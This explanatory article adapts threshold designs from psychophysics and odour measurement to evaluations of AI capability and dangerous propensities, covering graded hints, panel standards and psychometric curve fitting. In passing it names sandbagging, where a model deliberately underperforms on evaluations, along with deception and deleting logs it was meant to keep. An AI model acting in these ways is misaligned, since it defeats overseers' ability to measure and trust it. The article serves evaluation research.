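# Threshold designs from psychophysics and sensory science in evaluations of AI capability and dangerous behavior

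## What a threshold design is and what it would measure in an AI model

A threshold design is an experiment that finds how much of something it takes to produce a response. The experimenter varies one quantity in steps, counts how often the response occurs at each step, and reports the amount at which it occurs with a stated probability, usually 50%. The method comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to what people perceive. Gustav Fechner set out many of its techniques in 1860. Audiologists use it when they play louder and fainter tones to find the faintest one a patient can hear. Sensory laboratories use a related method to measure the strength of a smell, diluting the sample until a panel can no longer detect it. Evaluators can use the design to test AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior by varying how much help or provocation a model receives.

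A language model that fails a hard mathematics problem on its own may solve it when the prompt includes most of a worked solution. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tested how success changes between these two conditions. They reworded each solution so that the final answer did not appear, then put the first tenth of it in the prompt, then the first two tenths, and so on up to the whole. With the no-help condition, that makes eleven versions of every problem. On competition problems, each model tried each version ten times. Success rose smoothly with the amount shown, so the test produces a curve for each model, where an ordinary test would give a single number, often zero.

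### The basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. The mathematics test is an evaluation, and so is a test of whether a model can break into a computer network or will lie to a supervisor. A *run* is one attempt by a model at one task. The *level* is the amount of the varied quantity in one test condition, so a run with three tenths of the solution in the prompt has a level of 0.3.

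The *measured threshold* is the level at which a behavior occurs with a stated probability. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) defines the threshold in human perception the same way, as the stimulus level at which the probability of a choice reaches some value, such as 50%. The definition needs a probability because responses near the threshold are inconsistent. A patient may hear a faint tone on one trial and miss it on the next. A language model can likewise solve a problem on one run and fail it on another, because it normally picks its words partly at random.

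The *psychometric function* is the curve that gives the probability of a response at each level. Its lower end, which can be above 0%, is the *guess rate*, or how often evaluators record the response when the level is zero. For example, a model that picks at random on a four-option multiple-choice test has a guess rate of 25%. The curve may also end below 100% because of a *lapse rate*, which is how often the model still fails when the level makes the task trivial.

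*Elicitation* covers the prompting, tools, compute and training that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, presents it as a guard against underestimating models. It often involves building a *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's score in a given test and its score under stronger elicitation, and it can be very large. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites researchers who raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times with techniques that included tools and written step-by-step reasoning.

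The discussion so far concerns what a model can do, whereas *propensity* is how often it does something in given circumstances. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing a system can complete a task is weak evidence about when it will attempt it. According to *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, propensity tests concern which behaviors a model prioritizes in action. An evaluator doesn't need a theory of the model's motives to measure propensity, for example by counting how often it deletes a log file it was supposed to keep.

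A *judge*, who may be a person or another model, has to decide whether a given output counts as the behavior.

### Why one score at one setting says little

Suppose two models both fail a hacking task. One would have succeeded if someone had told it which web page was vulnerable, while the other would have failed even with the whole attack written out. An evaluator who runs the task once, without help, would score both zero.

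Pass-or-fail scoring hides partial success. In cybersecurity exercises, an attacker usually proves success by finding and submitting a hidden string called the "flag". *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) points out that a nearly complete attack earns nothing if the last submission fails. Scores close to the maximum have a similar problem, because large differences in capability produce only small differences in score there. The post *a benchmark is a sensor* shows this for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, using a simple model that converts scores into points on a general capability index. A score of 50% fixes an AI model's place on the index to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% fixes it only to within about 4. Scores close to the minimum are uninformative for the same reason, and that is where a new hazardous capability would first show up.

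The test setting also affects the result. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six leading models through four safety benchmarks and found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed measured safety by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points on otherwise identical items. One model that scored 90% on a test of social bias could score 99% with the answer options removed. The effect of scaffolds varied by model. Under a scaffold that splits a question into pieces and sends them to separate model calls, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on a test of sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy), while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim that leaves out how the capability was elicited "is really just a claim about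 a testing configuration."

Voudouris (2026) argues on philosophical grounds for varying the test conditions, because capabilities and propensities are dispositions, like fragility. People measure the fragility of a glass by the force at which it breaks, not by its average survival rate. On this view, an evaluator should measure mathematical capability by how performance changes as the task becomes more demanding, and a tendency to seek power by how unsafe behavior changes as incentives or cues vary.

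The analogy is good but slightly overstated. A threshold design varies one quantity and holds the rest fixed, so the measured threshold still applies only to one question format, one scaffold and one judge. It adds to the score by showing how far, and in which direction, the varied quantity would have to change for the model to succeed.

### The four quantities that studies vary

Hints are the most direct choice. The level might be the share of a solution the model sees, or a series of increasingly detailed pointers. Inference effort is the work a model does while answering, and its level might be the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or the number of attempts. Changes to the scaffold are another option, though they are harder to put in order. Further training changes the model itself, and the level is the amount of additional data or optimization needed before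 the behavior appears.

To vary pressure, the evaluator strengthens the incentives, instructions or situational cues that push a model toward some misbehavior, and looks for the point at which the model starts to misbehave. This measures propensity, whereas the other three mostly measure capability. The distinction is not exact, since further training can also weaken a model's refusals and so change what it is inclined to do.

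Van Adrichem and colleagues define hinting broadly, to include extra attempts and adaptation to the task as well as partial solutions. They set three requirements for any hinting method: the test at level zero must be identical to the original, success must rise predictably with the hint level, and success at any fixed level must rise predictably with the model's capability. These requirements are sensible for any capability threshold. The last matters most, because without it a low threshold might reflect little more than skill at using hints.

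Even a quantity that meets all three may lack a natural unit like the decibel, which means the same thing in every clinic. Half a solution means different things for different problems, and it matters whether the model sees the first half or a random half of the words. Two laboratories that both report a threshold of 0.6 may therefore have measured different things.

### Which way the scale runs, and who plays which role

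Smell laboratories measure how far a sample can be diluted before people can no longer smell it, so a higher number means a stronger odor. If an evaluation instead measures how much help a model needs to succeed, a lower threshold means a more capable model, just as a lower threshold for tones means better hearing. A low threshold is therefore the worrying result for a hazardous capability. An evaluator who wants a number that rises with capability can start with the full solution, remove pieces until the model fails, and report how much was removed, much as a smell laboratory dilutes a sample.

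The comparison with smell can mislead, because olfactometry, the measurement of odors, uses a human panel as the instrument to measure an unknown sample. In an AI test, the model is the unknown, like the patient in the hearing test. The hint corresponds to the tone, whose loudness the audiologist sets.

| | Odor measurement | Hearing test | Test of an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | Strength of the sample | Hearing of the patient | Capability or propensity of the model |
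| What the tester varies | Dilution | Loudness of the tone | Hints, effort, training or pressure |
| Who or what responds | The panel | The patient | The model |
| Who decides whether the response counts | The panel, by reporting a smell | The audiologist, by a fixed rule | The judge |

Judges play the role of the sensory panel by turning a messy output into a yes or a no, so their errors pass straight into the result. A panel with a poor sense of smell makes every sample seem weaker than it is. A lenient judge who accepts a half-working exploit as a success lowers a model's measured threshold even though the model has not changed. Such errors hardly matter in mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with the correct one, but they matter a great deal when the question is whether a laboratory protocol would work or whether a reply was deceptive. When Gringras compared a model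 judge with a simple keyword rule for spotting refusals, the keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

The hearing test is also a better guide than the jar of gas because a patient can pretend not to hear. A model can similarly perform below its capabilities on an evaluation, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls sandbagging. Finding a threshold by adding hints doesn't protect against sandbagging unless the evaluator has a separate reason to think the model's failures are real.

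### Measured thresholds and policy thresholds

AI developers use the word "threshold" in a different sense, to mean the degree of capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards (the *policy threshold*). Many developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to particular safeguards once their models reach such a threshold. Google DeepMind sets it at the point where access to the model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm, relative to existing tools.

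A policy threshold is a decision about risk, so it can't be read off a measured curve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a model that can help an amateur build a bioweapon in a way that "meaningfully" increases the harm they could do. Somebody has to decide what "meaningfully" means and which weapons count. Evaluators also can't ethically run the real test, so they use proxies, such as a multiple-choice exam on the steps for synthesizing a pathogen. A measured threshold describes how the model performs on such a proxy.

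The forum post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that a developer set a high-level capability threshold for each threat and then express it as a score on an evaluation. With a threshold design, that score could be a level, such as the amount of help a model needs to complete a proxy task in half its runs. A developer might decide, for instance, that stronger safeguards apply once the model needs no more help than a biology graduate could supply. The experiment would measure how the model's success rate changes with the amount of help, while the choice of a biology graduate as the benchmark would come from threat modeling, the study of who might cause harm and with what resources.

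Developers and regulators already think about elicitation in this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework under which the resources used for elicitation should match those available to the actors in the threat model. The EU's code of practice for AI developers sets much the same standard, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Google DeepMind concedes that a model's performance can always be improved further, so elicitation has no clear end point. A threshold design does not find one either, but it reports results across a range of levels of elicitation, so a reader who disagrees about a likely attacker's resources can look at a different part of the curve.

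A threshold design could also give earlier warning. Developers cannot test continuously, so they try to leave a safety buffer between the capability that triggers action and the capability they fear. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked for a continuous and "evenly-spaced" metric of dangerous capabilities partly so that developers could describe such buffers. If one model needs nine tenths of a solution to succeed and its successor needs six tenths, the developer can see the buffer shrinking even though both models score zero without help. Even spacing is harder to achieve, because a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 may not represent as much progress as a fall from 0.2 to 0.1.

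### What researchers have not yet tried

Researchers have used threshold methods on language models, mostly outside evaluations of capability and dangerous behavior. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) applies psychophysics to emotion. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) uses S-shaped curves over a "dose" of clues, with a zero-clue condition as a check. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive search for the strength of interference with a model's internal activity that lowers a judge's average score to 30 out of 100.

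Graded hints also exist for at least one hazardous capability. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of simulated cyberattacks, has three hint levels. In attacks on websites, the first hint raised the average success rate by about 12 percentage points and the second by only about 3, which suggests that finding the vulnerable page was a main obstacle. The pattern reversed in the later stages of an intrusion, where a map of the network added nothing on average and hints about specific vulnerabilities added about 13 points. But three levels are too few to show the shape of a curve, and the benchmark reports success rates without a threshold.

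No published study appears to have fitted a full curve over hint levels for a hazardous capability. Van Adrichem and colleagues wrote that they had not explored hinting for safety and red-teaming evaluations (red-teaming is the deliberate search for ways to make a model misbehave), and called this a "particularly worthwhile endeavor for future work." For long tasks, they suggested replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish from there. This could save considerable money, since they put the cost of a single run on the AI Security Institute's simulated networks at roughly $3,000 to $5,000. However, evaluators need a complete solution before they can give the model part of one. For a mathematics problem, that is a page of algebra, but for a biological weapon, they would have to write down the instructions that the safeguards exist to withhold, and then keep them secure.

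## How sensory laboratories measure thresholds by dilution

Odor laboratories routinely run threshold tests for clients, and regulators use the results to enforce limits on factories and farms. Different laboratories therefore need to get matching thresholds for the same sample, so standards bodies have specified how to dilute it, in what order to present the dilutions, what to ask the panelists and who may serve on the panel. An evaluator who wants comparable thresholds for AI models faces most of the same choices.

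The European standard for measuring odor is EN 13725, and its current edition is *Stationary source emissions* (2022), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). It measures an odor by the number of times a laboratory must dilute the gas before a panel has only a 50% chance of detecting it. At that dilution, the gas contains one European odor unit per cubic meter by definition, so a gas that needs 362-fold dilution has 362 units per cubic meter. CEN anchored the unit to n-butanol, an alcohol. One odor unit of any gas should get the same response from a panel as 123 micrograms of n-butanol in a cubic meter of clean air, which is about 40 parts per billion. The result doesn't measure how intense or unpleasant the undiluted gas smells, and CEN calls the relation between odor units and public nuisance "highly complex."

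### From the chimney to a number

Technicians first draw gas from the chimney into an odorless plastic bag. The sample starts to change at once, partly because gases such as hydrogen sulfide escape through several common bag materials. *Update on the revised EN 13725:2021* (Harreveld, 2021) gives the longest permitted storage time as 30 hours. Laboratories also run a field blank to check that the equipment and handling have not added a smell.

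An olfactometer then mixes the sample with odorless air in known proportions and blows the mixture out of a sniffing port. The dilution factor is the total volume divided by the sample volume, so one liter of sample in 511 liters of clean air gives a factor of 512. The operator starts at a dilution that nobody can smell and usually halves the dilution factor at each step, which doubles the concentration. In *A Comparative Study of Japanese and European Olfactometry Standards*, Ueno, Higuchi and colleagues continued the series until the assessor had detected the odor at two steps in a row.

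The assessor's threshold must lie somewhere between the last dilution they missed and the first they detected. The estimate is the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product. An assessor who misses the odor at 512-fold dilution and detects it from 256-fold has an estimate of √(512 × 256), or about 362. A panel of four might produce these results:

| Assessor | Last dilution missed | First dilution detected | Individual estimate |
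|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 128 | 181 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 362 |
| C | 512 | 256 | 362 |
| D | 1,024 | 512 | 724 |

The panel's value is the geometric mean of the four estimates, again 362, so the laboratory reports 362 odor units per cubic meter. An ordinary average would give 407, because assessor D's high result would outweigh assessor A's low one even though each is a factor of two from the middle. The geometric mean suits scales where each step multiplies the previous value by the same factor, such as a test that doubles an AI model's token budget at each step. It would not suit a test that adds a tenth of a solution at each step.

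Panels repeat the series because four people sniffing one series each is a weak basis for a legal measurement. In Ueno and colleagues' study, the laboratory also discarded the first round of olfactometer results, as the European method requires.

### Separating a good nose from a willingness to say yes

Suppose two assessors are equally sensitive to an odor, but one reports it at the slightest suspicion while the other waits until she is sure. If the laboratory only asks whether they smell anything, the first will appear more sensitive, perhaps by several dilution steps.

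Consistent results between tests don't rule out the effect of a readiness to say yes. Cook (2014), in *Quantitative measurement of odor detection thresholds using an air dilution olfactometer*, presented n-butanol to 182 young adults in rising concentrations and asked whether they could smell it, without any clean air for comparison. When 29 of them returned after 14 to 18 weeks, their new thresholds correlated at 0.75 with the old ones. That is a good figure for a smell test, but a person who was quick to say yes on the first test would probably be quick to say yes on the second. The average threshold was 22.5 ppb, well below the European reference of 40. The participants' youth and a readiness to say yes may each explain some of the difference.

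A blank is a presentation of clean air that the assessor can't tell from the others except by smell. Blanks measure the guess rate, which is how often an assessor reports a smell when there is none. A nutrition study, *Who Likes Sweets?*, alternated n-butanol with clean air and asked participants to press a button when they smelled something other than air. The test stopped only after at least two correct detections with no press on a blank. A few blanks will catch only the people who guess most often. Someone who says yes to a fifth of all blanks has a 41% chance of getting through four without a mistake.

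Forced choice is a stronger remedy. The assessor sniffs two or three ports, only one of which carries the odor, and must pick one even if they all smell the same. Being quick to report an odor doesn't help an assessor find the right port. The laboratory also knows the guess rate in advance, since an assessor who smells nothing will pick correctly from three ports a third of the time.

This changes the score that corresponds to the threshold. The international standard for three-way tests is ISO 13301, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Sensory Analysis* (2023). It assumes that an assessor either detects the odor and answers correctly, or detects nothing and guesses. If *d* is the probability of detection and *c* the probability of a correct answer, then

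*c* = *d* + (1 − *d*)/3.

Setting *d* to 50% gives a *c* of two thirds. Under this model, an assessor who is right 60% of the time has detected the odor in only 40% of trials. The model is a simplification, because a faint smell may make a correct guess more likely without being definitely detected. ISO 13301 mentions an alternative model that allows for this.

European laboratories may use either yes/no questions or forced choice, but their version of forced choice also asks assessors, after they pick a port, to rate their answer as "certain", "inkling" or "guess". As Harreveld explains, only the certain answers count toward the result, which makes it comparable with a yes/no test, and several interlaboratory comparisons support treating the two as equivalent. The extra question makes the result depend on the assessor's temperament again. Picking the wrong port still exposes a bold assessor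 who claims certainty without smelling anything, but nothing corrects for a cautious one who picks the right port and calls it a guess.

The scoring rule can affect a threshold estimate more than the choice of assessor does. For example, an assessor might pick the wrong port at 2,048-fold dilution and the right one at every later step, reporting a guess at 1,024, an inkling at 512 and certainty from 256 onward. The European rule gives an estimate of 362. A rule that counts every correct choice gives √(2,048 × 1,024), or about 1,448, four times as high.

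A judge who decides whether an AI model's reply was deceptive is also answering a yes/no question. This kind of test needs blanks too, which here are replies the evaluator already knows are not deceptive.

### What the American and international standards do differently

The American standard, ASTM E679, counts correct choices. *A Review of The Science and Technology of Odor Measurement* (2005), which the odor laboratory St. Croix Sensory wrote for the state of Iowa, traces the American methods back to 1957, when operators diluted samples by hand in glass syringes. E679 followed in 1979 and uses an olfactometer. At each step, 5 to 12 assessors choose among three presentations, and the concentration typically doubles from one step to the next. The assessors also report whether they only noticed a difference or could say that the sample smelled like something. The results give separate thresholds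 for detection and recognition, and recognition needs a stronger sample.

ISO 13301 covers tastes and flavors as well as smells, and describes a thorough method and a shortcut. In the thorough method, assessors judge each concentration many times and the laboratory fits a curve to the share of correct answers, a technique the next section explains. About 80 presentations are enough to estimate one person's threshold to within a factor of 2, and 200 presentations to within a factor of 1.5.

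The shortcut, which ASTM E679 also uses, presents each concentration once and takes the geometric mean of the strongest concentration the assessor missed and the next one up. ISO 13301 itself calls the shortcut "risky and imprecise," and its worked example shows why. Nine people sniffed chimney gas at six dilutions, from 3,645-fold down to 15-fold, each three times as concentrated as the last. The first assessor was right at 1,215 and 405, wrong at 135, and right again at 45 and 15. The rule counts the two early successes as lucky guesses and gives an estimate of 78-fold. Another assessor was right at all six dilutions, and a third was wrong at the strongest concentration, so neither had a threshold inside the range. The calculation assumed that the former would have missed the next weaker concentration and the latter would have detected the next stronger one. The nine estimates ran from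 9-fold to 6,313-fold, and the panel's value was 209-fold.

Lucky guesses also bias the shortcut. Each consecutive correct guess just below an assessor's true threshold makes the assessor seem one step more sensitive. With a one-in-three chance of guessing right each time, lucky runs average half a step, which overstates sensitivity by a factor of about 1.7 with threefold steps and 1.4 with twofold steps. An evaluator who stops raising the hint level as soon as an AI model gets a multiple-choice question right would overrate the model for the same reason.

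### Rising and falling series

In all three standards, assessors receive weak samples before strong ones, mainly because of adaptation, the temporary loss of sensitivity that follows continued exposure to a smell. After a strong sample, a faint one may seem like clean air.

In a rising series, assessors know that the smell will arrive eventually, so some will anticipate it and say yes a step early. Others may get into the habit of saying no and continue for a step too long. Forced choice prevents most errors of anticipation, because assessors who expect a smell still don't know which port it will come from. Randomly placed blanks help in a yes/no test.

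Japan's official method, the triangle odor bag method, instead starts with a strong sample and dilutes it threefold at each step. The operator fills three 3-liter bags with clean air, injects some of the sample into one of them with a syringe, and asks the assessor which bag smells. A descending series risks adaptation, but it lets assessors learn the smell before it becomes hard to detect.

| Standard | Order | Usual step | Assessor's task |
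|---|---|---|---|
| EN 13725 | Weak to strong | 2 | Say yes or no, or pick a port and rate certainty |
| ASTM E679 | Weak to strong | 2 | Pick one of three |
| ISO 13301 | Weak to strong | 2 for precision, 3 to 5 for a rough result | Pick one of three |
| Triangle bag | Strong to weak | 3 | Pick one of three bags |

Ueno and colleagues tested both the Japanese and the European method on two groups of six people. One group's threshold for the solvent m-xylene was 98 ppb with bags and 90 ppb with the olfactometer. For n-butanol, the same group's thresholds were 20 and 40 ppb. Across six industrial and agricultural samples, the largest difference between the methods in either group was about 2.5-fold, and most were much smaller. The direction of the series therefore doesn't seem to have a large effect. But the methods also differ in step size and equipment, which could have offset an effect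 of order, and groups of six are too small to reveal a modest bias.

The same study found that dilution equipment can also introduce error into measured thresholds. Chemical analysis of the diluted gas showed that the olfactometer delivered 46% less hydrogen sulfide than its settings implied at a dilution of about 10,000. The bags were accurate to within 12% for all three gases tested.

AI evaluators can avoid order effects more easily than odor laboratories can. If they test each hint level in a separate run with nothing carried over, weaker hints can't affect how the model responds to stronger ones. If they add hints one at a time within a conversation, the model's earlier failed attempts stay in the context. The result then depends on the order of the hints and is closer to a measure of performance under tutoring.

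### Choosing people who smell alike

According to ISO 13301, people differ in their sensitivity to a single substance by a factor of 100, 1,000 or more. Practice removes some of this difference, and the rest comes from the people themselves. An individual's threshold falls over the first few tests and should settle after three to five. Poor training can extend the range of thresholds upward by a factor of 10 to 100.

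Dutch laboratories began a joint study in 1989. According to St. Croix Sensory, their results differed by factors of 3 to 20 in the first year, mostly because of differences between assessors. The laboratories then stopped trying to make panels represent the public and kept only assessors with similar sensitivity to n-butanol. By 1993, their results differed by a factor of 2 to 3.

This approach carried over into EN 13725. A candidate must give at least ten threshold estimates for n-butanol, spread over at least three sessions with a day or more between them. The geometric mean must fall between 20 and 80 ppb, within a factor of two of the 40 ppb reference, which excludes people with an unusually keen nose as well as those with a dull one. The standard deviation of the candidate's results on a logarithmic scale, converted back to a ratio, must also be below 2.3. This means that about two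 thirds of a person's results should lie within a factor of 2.3 of their own average.

These rules exclude many people. For *Key Odorants from Pig Production Based on Improved Measurements of Odor Threshold*, researchers took 24 to 30 measurements from each of 18 candidates and chose eight. Ueno and colleagues gave the Japanese and European entrance tests to the same 20 people. Eighteen passed the Japanese test, which uses five odorants and aims only to exclude people with a poor sense of smell. Only six or seven passed the European test (the paper gives both figures).

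Six months after the entrance test, the people who had passed the European test and those who had failed it no longer differed significantly in their sensitivity to n-butanol. Ueno and colleagues concluded that some people's sensitivity may drift considerably over time. Laboratories therefore keep retesting their panels.

Most Italian laboratories once selected and checked assessors with repeated samples of n-butanol at a single concentration, 60 parts per million. *Improvement of olfactometric measurement accuracy and repeatability by optimization of panel selection* showed that assessors could learn to give the answers that kept them qualified, regardless of what they smelled, a behavior it called "smartening." A 60 ppm sample reaches 40 ppb at 1,500-fold dilution, and the whole accepted range lies between 750-fold and 3,000-fold, which is only two doublings. An assessor who learns roughly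 when to respond can therefore pass a yes/no test while relying little on smell.

The researchers then designed a less repetitive procedure. It was more selective, and the laboratory's later measurements of n-butanol were more accurate and precise. This is probably the most useful warning in the odor literature for people who test AI. The Italian assessors had a reason to pass and a test that never changed, and a developer who optimizes a model against a fixed evaluation is in much the same position. A hint series with a constant starting point and constant steps would also be easy to learn, so evaluators should vary both.

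### How closely laboratories agree

Competent laboratories can still disagree widely after three decades of standardization. Klarenbeek, Ogink and van der Voet (2014), in *Odor measurements according to EN 13725*, analyzed 412 measurements from ten rounds of proficiency testing, in which several laboratories measure the same gas. For odorants other than n-butanol, in 95% of cases, single measurements by two laboratories could differ by a factor of up to 6.3.

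Stöckel, Cordes and colleagues (2018), in *Scents in the stack*, got similar results from a more realistic setup. They built a 23-meter-high replica of a factory chimney, fed precise doses of odorant into it, and had 38 accredited participants take and measure their own samples over six rounds. The corresponding factor was about 4 for n-butanol and between 4.4 and 10 for five other odorants. In one round, the chimney contained 591 odor units of n-butanol, and participants reported values from 234 to 1,682.

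Repeating a measurement in one laboratory shows little of how much results differ between laboratories. For n-butanol, the standard deviation of results was equivalent to about 16% within a laboratory and about 58% between laboratories. The average across all the laboratories gave a much better estimate of the n-butanol threshold, 106 micrograms per cubic meter, which is not far from the official value of 123.

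A likely cause is that sensitivity to n-butanol is a poor predictor of sensitivity to other odorants. Stöckel and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well participants measured n-butanol and how well they measured the other odorants. Antonsson, Cordes and colleagues (2024), in *Odor emission measurements*, confirmed the problem for individual assessors, using the responses of 368 assessors in 21 proficiency tests. Their simulations also showed that larger panels would only modestly reduce disagreement between laboratories, which they attributed to laboratories not choosing their assessors at random. According to *The bombshell that Mr Antonsson and his collaborators have just dropped*, a commentary on an odor industry website, some German laboratories change their assessors to suit the type of odor. This makes each laboratory's results more consistent but increases disagreement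 between laboratories.

The revised European standard lets laboratories add other reference odorants if they first establish how much of each is equivalent to 123 micrograms of n-butanol. Polvara, Scolieri and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental secondary reference odour mass (SROM) measurement for selected four odorants*, did this for four substances and found that assessors' responses generally varied less for other odorants than for n-butanol. But responses to acetaldehyde varied more, and people sensitive to it tended, if anything, to be less sensitive to n-butanol. Stöckel and colleagues doubt that a different reference substance would solve the problem, because all six of their odorants, including two mixtures, produced a wide scatter. Qualifying assessors on substances that resemble the gas they will measure is more promising. Similarly, AI judges' accuracy on easy or familiar outputs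 may not carry over to hazardous ones.

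## Fitting the response curve and choosing which levels to test

The shortcut in ISO 13301 lets one lucky guess shift the result by a whole step, whereas a fitted curve draws on every answer. Psychophysicists usually write the curve as

*p*(*x*) = *g* + (1 − *g* − *l*) × *F*(*x*; *a*, *b*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of the response at level *x*, *g* is the guess rate, *l* is the lapse rate, *a* is the threshold and *b* is the slope. *F* is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and the rest of the formula squeezes it into the space between the guess rate and the ceiling that lapses impose. As Treutwein and Strasburger point out in *Fitting the psychometric function*, toxicologists, geneticists and materials researchers have the same problem of fitting curves to yes/no data. Nothing in the mathematics requires the subject to be a person.

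### What the four parameters mean for a language model

The guess rate is 25% on a four-option test but close to zero when the model has to write out a number. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of honest replies as deceptive, a test of deception has a guess rate of at least 3%. In a hearing test, a listener can only guess when the tone has zero loudness, but a capable model may solve a problem without a hint, so its success rate at hint level zero can include real ability as well as luck.

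Even with the whole solution in its prompt, a model may lapse because it runs out of tokens, puts its answer in the wrong format or refuses the request. *Bayesian inference for psychometric functions* (Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann, 2005) treats a lapse as a random guess, which is sometimes right. If a model guesses blindly in 4% of its runs on a four-option test, the top of its curve therefore drops by only 3 percentage points.

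The threshold *a* is the level at which *F* reaches 0.5. When the guess and lapse rates are zero, the model succeeds half the time at that level. With a guess rate of 25% and a lapse rate of 2%, it succeeds 61.5% of the time, which is halfway between the two ends of the curve. An evaluator who reports "the threshold" of a multiple-choice test should therefore say whether it is the middle of the curve or the level that gives 50% success.

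The slope *b* measures how quickly success rises around the threshold. Suppose two models both have a threshold of six tenths of a solution, but *b* is 20 for the first and 5 for the second, and *F* is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*b*(*x* − *a*))). Given two tenths of the solution, the first model succeeds in 0.03% of runs and the second in 12%. For a hazardous capability, the second model is much more worrying, and the threshold alone would not show it. Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016), in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, prefer to report the width of the curve, which is the distance between the levels at which *F* reaches 5% and 95%. The width is in the same units as the level, and for a logistic curve it is about 5.9/*b*.

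Other popular choices for *F* are the cumulative normal distribution and the Weibull function. According to Kuss and colleagues, estimates of threshold and slope rarely differ significantly between them.

### Finding the best curve

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameters that make the observed results most probable. Suppose an evaluator gives a model ten runs at each of four hint levels. The table compares the results with two logistic curves, both with a slope of 10 and no guessing or lapses.

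| Hint level | Successes in 10 runs | Predicted if *a* = 0.5 | Predicted if *a* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 5% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 27% | 12% |
| 0.6 | 7 | 73% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 95% | 88% |

Each success contributes the predicted probability of success, and each failure contributes the predicted probability of failure. The likelihood is the product of all 40 probabilities. Because this product is tiny, software adds up their logarithms to get the log-likelihood. The log-likelihood is −13.2 for a threshold of 0.5 and −15.7 for a threshold of 0.6, so the results are about 11 times as probable under the first curve. A search over both parameters ends at a threshold of 0.5 and a slope of about 12.

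The estimates also need error bars. Kuss and colleagues describe the parametric bootstrap, which simulates new results at the same levels as if the fitted curve were true, then fits a curve to them. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the simulated thresholds forms the confidence interval. Any error in the original fit carries over to the interval, and Schütt and colleagues cite three studies that found bootstrap intervals too narrow. They recommend Bayesian estimation instead, which starts from a range of plausible parameter values and reweights them by how well each explains the results.

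For the 40 runs in the table, a standard large-sample approximation gives a threshold between 0.42 and 0.58 and a slope between 5 and 19. The threshold estimate is precise enough to be useful, but the slope estimate is too imprecise to show how often the model succeeds with very small hints. Measuring that would require many more runs.

### One careless failure can flatten the curve

Many experimenters once fixed the lapse rate at zero, which assumes that a subject never fails an easy trial. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, showed that this can badly distort the slope of the fitted curve. In their example, a visual detection task with two options and six levels, the observer had been right on the first 49 of 50 trials at the highest level. If the observer blinked and guessed wrong on the last trial, the slope fell from 1.045 to 0.560. When the fit allowed for lapses,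 the slope hardly changed, at 1.062.

This happens because a failure lowers the log-likelihood sharply when the curve predicts almost certain success. Suppose a curve predicts 99.9% success when a model sees the whole solution, and the model fails one run because it formats its answer badly. That failure adds ln(0.001), or about −6.9, to the log-likelihood. A failure where the curve predicts 50% success adds only about −0.7, so the formatting error counts as much as ten failures near the threshold. If the ceiling is fixed at 100%, the fit can reduce this penalty only by changing the threshold or flattening the curve to lower the predicted success rate. If the fit allows a lapse rate of 2%, the predicted chance of failure becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.021, and the failure adds only about −3.9.

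Wichmann and Hill then simulated observers with lapse rates from 0% to 5%, using seven arrangements of levels and between 120 and 960 trials. Fixing the lapse rate at zero made estimated slopes up to 30% too shallow and shifted thresholds by up to 8% of the range of levels. Adding trials narrowed the confidence intervals without reducing the bias, so with 960 trials the 95% interval often missed the true value. Fixing the lapse rate at another small value worked only if that value was within about one percentage point of the true rate. Wichmann and Hill therefore recommended estimating the lapse rate from the data, within limits of 0% and 6%, and reported that this left thresholds and slopes essentially unbiased given enough trials.

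Prins repeated the simulations in 2012 and confirmed the bias from ignoring lapses, but found that estimating the lapse rate did not remove it, especially when an adaptive method chose the levels. According to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, software for fitting these curves, problems arise when an experiment includes few or no trials at levels easy enough for performance to have reached its ceiling. The data then contain almost no information about lapses, and a higher lapse rate combined with a different threshold or slope can fit them about equally well.

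AI evaluators can avoid this dispute with modest extra effort by measuring the lapse rate directly. To do this, they can run the easiest level many times, for example with the full solution in the prompt. They should check the 6% limit before adopting it. Wichmann and Hill chose it for trained human observers, and suggested that anyone who lapses more often needs encouragement "or possibly replacement." Evaluators can't replace the model they are testing, and a model that refuses one request in ten regardless of the hint has a lapse rate of 10%.

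### Checking that the curve fits

Software will fit an S-shaped curve to any results, even results that don't follow one. The usual measure of misfit is the deviance, which is twice the gap in log-likelihood between the fitted curve and a model that matches every observed success rate exactly. A large deviance means the points lie further from the curve than chance would explain.

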